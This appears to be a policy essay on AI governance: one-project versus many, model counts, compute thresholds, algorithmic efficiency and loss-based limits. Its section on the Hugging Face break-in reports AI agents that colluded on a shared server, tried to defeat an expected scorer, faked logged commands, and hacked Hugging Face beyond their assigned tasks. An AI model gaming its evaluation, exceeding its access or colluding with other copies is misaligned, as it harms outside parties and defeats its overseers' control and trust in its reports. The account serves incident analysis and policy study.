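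The main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Whoever controlled it would control the most capable AI in the world, and no rival would be strong enough to check them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, made this their chief worry in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed centralisation. International membership would help only if the other members had real authority over the staff and the chips, which could be hard to arrange in a US-led project with its data centres in America.

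If every government and company depended on one project's AI model, a hidden flaw in it would affect all of them. Shared software has already caused failures of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, while machines without its software kept working. With only one AI project, there would also be no comparable model to help find the flaw or take over the work.

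The choice between one developer and several depends largely on whether the world could recover from a single failure. If one uncontrollable system would be enough to end human control permanently, the chance that at least one developer fails matters most, and one developer is better than five. If other developers could help contain the damage, the chance that all of them fail together matters more. For five independent developers, each with a 1% chance of failure per year, the yearly chance that at least one fails is 4.9%, and the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. Shared methods make developers more likely to fail together, so the first figure is too high and the second is far too low.

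### Models and training runs

A count of large models is mainly useful to regulators for estimating their workload, because each new model needs testing and may have abilities that nobody predicted. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence in each range. Epoch AI predicted in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 models if investment disappointed to about 80 if it boomed.

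The number of models above 10^25 FLOP has certainly grown. Besides the 33 models it counted above the threshold, Epoch AI had another 22 in mid-2025 that it thought were probably below it but could not rule out. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

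There is less evidence for 10^26 FLOP. The mid-2025 list put only two models above that threshold, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. In September 2026, the largest run in Epoch AI's figures was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's forecast had assumed that the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year, which would have made it roughly ten times that size by then. Either the largest runs are growing more slowly or companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders to measure the growth. Secrecy was already a problem in 2025, when ten of the list's 33 entries were marked as speculative.

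A threshold that moves with the largest run would keep the regulator's workload much steadier. Kumar and Manning expected about 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. But the models below the threshold would also grow larger every year.

A strict limit on the number of models would need to define what counts as one model, and fine-tuning makes that difficult. Epoch AI counts a new model only when there has been a new large training run. It therefore counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because R1 is V3 with further post-training, although users would notice that R1 reasons at length and V3 does not. A rule that counted each version on sale would count them as two. It can also be unclear how Epoch AI's rule applies. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 separately, but notes that o1 probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If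 that model was GPT-4o itself, the rule would count the two as one.

If the law allowed each developer three models, a company could present a heavily altered model as an update to an old one. Limits on pretraining runs would be harder to evade, because a large run occupies a data centre for weeks and, as Belfield points out, only a few companies do one, once or twice a year. But counting runs would miss everything a developer adds in post-training. A run that produces one carefully guarded model would also count the same as a run whose model outsiders turn into hundreds of variants.

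### Copies: the Hugging Face break-in

A few models can still cause a lot of trouble if a developer runs many copies of them. In July 2026 hundreds of copies, working together without permission, broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a detailed independent account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the researchers were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent six days at OpenAI.

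OpenAI was testing agents, AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a target program and a specific security flaw, which the agent had to use to retrieve a secret string of characters. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given one of these impossible tasks often started looking for ways to cheat.

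Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all downloaded software through the same internal server. There had been warnings about this server. By 26 June agents were leaving messages for one another on it, and one had gained administrator access. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July and then launched tens of thousands of agents.

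Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task created a folder on the server and used the folder's name to ask for help. Other agents found it and replied the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent had suggested how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting the calculated flags would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym, and their reasoning logs show that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up that check, but the agents spent the following days trying to defeat it.

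They organised this work on a large scale. One agent with a big computing budget sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the group.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning it found that a specially prepared dataset could make a Hugging Face server reveal private files. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers, and the agents spread through its internal systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, and less for answers to steal. The agents' logs show that they recognised the attack as outside their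 assigned tasks.

Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

Some details remain uncertain. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. It made errors, some of which the investigators caught only later. Agents had also faked some of the commands recorded in about 7% of the transcripts, though the faked commands the investigators found were all small, obvious tests. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public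 information from their report.

### What a limit would have changed

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a limit on released models would not have covered it. A limit on developers would have made no difference unless it had excluded OpenAI.

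A strict limit on all trained models, including unreleased ones, might have helped. If OpenAI could have kept only one model, it would probably have chosen one it could sell, and the prototype, which its staff called "highly persistent", would not have existed. But copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack, and OpenAI could have run thousands more of them. If the prototype was a further-trained version of an existing model, OpenAI might also have argued that it did not count separately. The published account omits some of the training details needed to settle this.

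A limit on running copies would address the cause more directly, whether or not the two models were above a size threshold. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a long time. But the limit would have had to be very low, because the message board was busy with only 53 agents, and two agents made the most important breakthroughs in the attack. A popular chatbot needs far more copies than that to serve its customers, and nobody can count the copies of a model that people have downloaded.

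Those customers' copies are less worrying because they normally have no shared place to leave messages. The agents at OpenAI had one, along with powerful tools, days of running time and an impossible task. A rule limiting how many agents can communicate or share access to a system would target this arrangement more directly than a limit on the total number of copies.

The copies were also far from independent. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. In a group of 533 people, somebody would probably have refused and warned the company. Copies of one model had the same training, so if one is willing to join an attack, most of the others probably are too.

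## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

The sceptic's first premise, that size does not closely track dangerous capability, is truer of models close in size than of models far apart. A model trained with a thousand times more compute than another is nearly always more capable. When the difference is only threefold, compute is a poor guide to which model is better, and any legal limit will have models just above and just below it.

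### Large differences in compute

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's compute to its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. The best-known come from the 2020 paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues that also gave the rule for counting compute. If developers choose the model size well for their compute budget, then roughly

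loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Some of the trends in the paper held over a ten-million-fold range. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

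Researchers also compare compute with test scores, because a lower loss does not show whether a model can write software or plan an experiment. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the two for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would therefore score about 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times.

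Training compute accounted for most of the performance of the best-scoring models. The compute used to train them rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, far more than efficiency improved. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best late one. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the second figure depends on an outside estimate.

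### Models of similar size

Training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, even though a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Among ten major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation.

Much of the remaining variation came from differences between individual models. After adjusting for compute, release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. By their formula, two models with the same training compute could therefore score about 65% and 35%.

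DeepMind had shown in 2022 how this can happen. Its model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while its later model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla still scored more than seven percentage points higher on a broad exam-style test, because DeepMind had found a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

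On a set of difficult mathematics problems, which test a narrower skill, the 41-fold gap in efficiency grew to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. Finding software flaws and troubleshooting laboratory work are also narrow skills, so compute may predict them less well than it predicts general knowledge, although Mertens and colleagues tested neither.

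A 41-fold difference is small compared with a 5,000-fold one, but larger than the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's order. Both sides of the dispute can therefore find support in the same data. Compute explains most of the progress from the models of 2022 to those of 2025, but it is a poor guide to which models near a legal threshold are more capable.

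### How fast the required compute falls

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Researchers can't observe this gain in algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement between older and newer models the extra compute should have produced, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The estimate therefore also includes gains from anything else that improved the models, such as better data.

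According to the most cited estimate, from 2024, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall per year. The estimate covers 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which still uses that estimate, gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) got a similar answer, about threefold a year, by tracking the falling price of running open models at a given test score and removing the effect of falling hardware prices.

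Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines scores from many tests into a single scale of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the resulting estimate at about sixfold a year. In the newest measurement across many developers, published in February 2026, Mertens and colleagues found that shared improvements in technique cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between their first and last groups of models. The midpoints of those groups are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

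Two estimates lie well outside this range. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them.

If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today will cost 10^26 / r^t after t years:

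| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, same data and model size | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 2.7-fold | 2024 estimate, halving every 8.4 months | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 3.5-fold | Mertens and colleagues, converted to a yearly rate | 2.9 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
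| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, record-setting models | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the capability would drop below the EU's threshold after about 15 months and below the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty after about two years and seven months. By the end of the third year, 1,000 H100 chips would be enough to reproduce the capability in two weeks. At the 3.5-fold rate, the drop would take 22 months for the EU's threshold and more than three and a half years for MIRI's ceiling.

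The last row should not be read as a forecast, because it implies that after three years a single H100 chip could match a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two weeks, which is very hard to believe. MIRI's method follows the most efficient models, so it will show faster progress than a method that follows typical ones. It also relies on Epoch AI's compute figures, which leave out the compute that stronger models use to generate training data. When a small model learns a great deal from a larger one, the method therefore counts the gain as algorithmic progress.

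According to *The Closing Window* (2026), regulators have to keep lowering a compute limit as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. Eventually the necessary hardware fits in clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough, limits on compute would be unworkable.

The table may exaggerate the problem for a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that past algorithmic progress mostly helped large training runs. A technique that cuts the compute needed by a factor of six at 10^26 FLOP might save much less at 10^24, so small runs would not catch up as quickly as the arithmetic implies. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that developers had needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm the largest ones. If so, a world that allowed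 only small runs would also discover new algorithms more slowly. But researchers may have favoured techniques for large runs because they were doing large runs, and a cap would give them a strong reason to work on techniques for small ones.

The table may also be out of date in the other direction, because its rates don't reflect the leading models of 2026. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. This estimate measures ability, not efficiency, but Anthropic has since said that many of its recent gains came from better algorithms.

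### Epoch AI's three problems

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argues that lowering the compute threshold every year or so to account for better pretraining algorithms would not be enough, because developers have changed how they train models. Pretraining took up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now get much of a model's ability from other stages.

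The first problem is that some operations add far more ability than others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50% on difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training behind these gains took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. The comparison assumes that o1 builds on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed. That assumption fits with figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan showing almost the same pretraining loss for both models, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

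DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case, because DeepSeek named the model it started from. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% in 8,000 steps, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A simple total of training compute counts those operations the same as any others. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models.

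When Epoch AI wrote about the three problems, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Two more tenfold increases would have made reasoning training larger than pretraining, so the pace could not last long. As reasoning training takes a larger share of compute, it also raises the total, so a threshold that counts it will catch more of these models. However, two models with the same total can still differ greatly in how that compute was split between pretraining and reasoning training.

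The second problem is deciding which compute to count. Developers often train on text that another model wrote. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that text took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, which is unusually high. The EU's rules count such compute, but Biden's order did not. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a model and another quarter of that to generate the training text, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 under the EU's rules, just above their threshold, and 9 × 10^24 under Biden's order.

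Distillation causes a larger omission, since most rules leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. Reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also cause a larger omission. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a strong reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A longer list of what counts as training compute would help, but developers keep inventing new methods. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, learned from practice environments that other models had built, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

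The third problem is that a finished model's abilities depend on how people use it. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files and programming tools, which makes it a much better programmer without any further training. A model can also do better by using more compute to answer each question. In December 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built around visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two compute settings. With the same training, it solved 75.7% of the puzzles at the lower setting and 87.5% at the higher one, which used 172 times as much compute.

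Longer reasoning is expensive, which limits who can use it and how often. The expense does little to stop a government or a criminal group with one very valuable question. Because of the expense, a regulator who tests a model at release on a modest budget may also underestimate what someone will get out of it a year later.

### Hooker's critique of 2024

Several of these objections predate the models that illustrate them. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. She argued that compute thresholds, as governments were applying them, were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

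Much of the evidence in Sara Hooker's "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy" consists of small models that did better than larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B from the year before with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in compute is smaller, because Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate, which is proportional to parameters times tokens, Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. A fixed compute threshold could still cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

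Hooker also listed techniques that improve a model for little or no extra training compute, including step-by-step reasoning, tools, better data and longer thinking during use. She expected these to weaken the link between training compute and ability, and that prediction has held up very well. Reasoning models became the main line of development within months, and small models kept overtaking larger ones. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the least compute needed to reach a modest score on their test fell 50-fold over about two years.

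Her doubts about whether scale would remain the main source of progress have held up less well. Half a year later, Caputo (2025) went further in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointing to growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". For a while that seemed right. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's loss figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but a large improvement since. Anyone who concluded in early 2025 that larger or better pretraining no longer mattered would have been wrong within two years.

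Hooker recommended keeping compute thresholds but adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk in an index. The EU and California instead wrote fixed thresholds into law, with provisions for changing them.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The most direct evidence against a 10^26 FLOP threshold came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which trains frontier models. On 4 December 2026 he said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. IT之家 reports that he credited many recent gains to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research, even if training runs did not grow much. McCandlish led the 2020 scaling-laws paper with Kaplan, so he was not inclined to dismiss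 the importance of compute.

Developers usually keep training compute figures secret, and outsiders had guessed too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenter Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had estimated the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations but now thought the figure was much lower. The number format may explain part of his error. Chips can do two to four times as many operations per second at lower precision, so an estimate based on hardware depends on which format the developer used. According to the thread, McCandlish clarified that the Anthropic figures include post-training, so compute spent on reinforcement learning doesn't explain why they are lower than the estimate.

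The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If they did, the most capable models in the field may still be above that threshold, with strong but slightly less capable models below it. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

McCandlish also said that relying on a 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because the models belonged to OpenAI and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses that threshold, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. *Newsom orders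 California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) explains that the law also requires a high level of harm before a company has to report an incident. Nobody died in the break-in, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it even if the models had used ten times as much compute.

Governor Gavin Newsom's response in September also supports this conclusion. He asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", a change that would affect which kinds of events are reported and is unrelated to training compute.

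The disclosure also matters for treaties that depend on finding large clusters of chips. Some commenters in the LessWrong thread concluded that a secret project would be easier than treaty designers had assumed. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute it takes to produce the dangerous abilities. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and techniques have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, or 100,000 H100 chips running for a month, which would be very difficult to hide. His starting figure is a guess, and another year or two of progress at the rates in the table would greatly reduce the compute required.

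### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, in their 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. But they argue that a regulator needs some way to decide which of many thousands of models to examine, and that compute is the best available. It is easy to calculate, and a developer knows it before training starts. Outsiders can check it against hardware and spending, and evading a threshold usually means training a weaker model. A threshold also spares small companies and universities, which cannot afford runs of that size. Heim and Koessler would have officials look at tests of the model itself, rather than rely on compute alone, when deciding what safeguards it needs.

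A compute threshold for deciding which models to test can tolerate many false positives. Testing a harmless model costs the developer little compared with a training run worth tens of millions of dollars, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may never be tested. The threshold should therefore be well below the compute at which a dangerous ability typically appears.

The spread that Mertens and colleagues measured gives a rough idea of how far the threshold should be below the compute an ability typically takes. Suppose a worrying ability typically takes 10^26 FLOP. If the 41-fold range in efficiency is symmetrical, a model at the 90th percentile needs about 6.4 times less compute than a typical one, since 6.4 × 6.4 ≈ 41. A threshold of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would then catch nine in ten models with that ability. A year later, with efficiency improving 3.5-fold, the threshold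 would have to be about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Accounting for differences between developers would lower it further. A lower threshold means more models to test, and Epoch AI had already counted 33 above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

Defenders of the filter can reply that its main purpose is to catch new abilities when they first appear, so it does not need to catch every later model that has them. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that better algorithms help small developers catch up but also let the largest ones go further, so the largest developers should usually reach a new ability first. Epoch AI agrees that frontier capabilities will probably continue to come from the models with the most compute, and considers training compute a reasonable way to choose models for scrutiny.

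Anthropic's figures are evidence against the strong version of that claim. Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Several of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of that, so a regulator who examined only the largest runs would have missed them. The weaker version still holds, because training a frontier model takes far more compute than nearly all developers can afford. McCandlish did not propose giving up on compute thresholds. Anthropic wants the threshold set at 10^25 FLOP, which it expects would cover more of its own models.

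Lowering a compute threshold works better when the threshold is a filter that selects models for testing than when it is a cap on training, because a lower cap would forbid every additional model it covered. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would have allowed Anthropic to train most of its 2026 models, and the cap itself would not have required any testing.

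## Pretraining loss as a limit in place of compute

A fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing limits on pretraining loss instead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with figures showing that a loss limit would have stopped a weaker model before a stronger one.

### Loss and perplexity

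Suppose a text reads "She filled the kettle to make tea", and a model has seen everything except the last word. The model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Its loss depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually came:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next word)

If the correct next token is "tea", a model that gave it a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token. A probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0, and certainty gives a loss of zero. Developers average the loss over every token in a test text. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average is 0.77.

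Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, or about 2.2 here, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is therefore another name for loss. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains how loss relates to file compression. If the loss is calculated with base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of bits per token that someone with the model needs to store the text. This is why Pachocki calls pretrained models "compressors".

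Pretraining loss reflects gains in algorithmic efficiency, because better algorithms reach a lower loss with the same compute. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, which is in the middle of the range of recent estimates. By the 2020 scaling law, a developer that used the same compute every year would lower its loss by about 6% a year, while its FLOP count would stay the same. A developer already at a loss limit would have to cut its compute 3.5-fold each year to stay there. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

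An inspector can estimate compute from the hardware but has to run the model to check its loss. Still, a developer can forecast the loss from smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and can stop training when the loss reaches the limit.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki made his case in OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's internal loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on text it had kept out of training, so that the models could not have memorised it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the text was a fixed snapshot of the company's own code.

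| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model began solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Pachocki expects further major abilities but does not know which |

The percentages are geometric means, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. They show that prediction changed little compared with ability. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have foreseen which abilities would appear at which loss.

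In his view, surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, while later training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. He thinks AI could help produce a burst of fundamental improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, since researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. A limit on pretraining loss would apply no matter how much of the research AI had done. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss already fell steeply in 2026, and that the company credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation.

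The link between loss and ability is less certain than it looks in the table. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical results arrived with the model that had a loss of 0.76, but notes that everything else about the models was improving too, so the timing does not prove that lower loss caused the results. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it. Developers now train on more code than they used to, which would make newer models look better on a test made of code.

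Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes out and looks for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to work less well as loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

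OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, but it is still an outline. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the post does not define the milestone, explain how to measure it or name anyone to verify it. Pachocki also did not specify the first limit. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not propose stopping there.

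Mint's *Explained* sets out weaknesses of the measure that Pachocki himself listed. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. Loss also does not reflect advances outside pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

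The fourth weakness is that nobody knows how low loss can go. Some text is impossible to predict with certainty, since the woman with the kettle might have made coffee. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would close 38% of the remaining gap. If it were 0.3, the same step would close only 13%. Pachocki expects that near the lowest possible loss, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in ability, so equal steps between limits would become riskier as models improved.

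### GPT-4.5 and o3

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning.

To show this, Kaplan compared loss with a capability score from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to compare students who took different exams. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, the index places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model's score reflects how difficult its tests were, and not every model needs to have taken every test. According to related notes on Epoch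 AI, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's scale. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year on the public index, so if the two scales have similar units, that difference equals about nine months of progress. A limit that allowed GPT-4o and blocked o3 would have had to fall within the 0.002 gap between their losses.

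Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to ensure that no permitted model is too capable.

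Pachocki's supporters can partly defend a limit that blocks GPT-4.5 before o3. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the reasoning training it had given o3. If pretraining determines how much later training can improve a model, GPT-4.5 had more potential than o3, and a cautious regulator might have been right to stop it first. But this argument doesn't address o3, which scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o even though its loss was almost the same.

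Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a loss limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicted each model's score on the public index from its base model's loss and its release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a loss limit, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

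Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the pace of progress, and adds that half might even be the right amount. He is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would also put more effort into post-training than these developers did, which would make the limit less effective. But the limit might also be more effective than the result suggests, because makers of open-weight models can learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, and a limit that applied to everyone would slow that source of improvement.

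### Gaming and reinforcement learning

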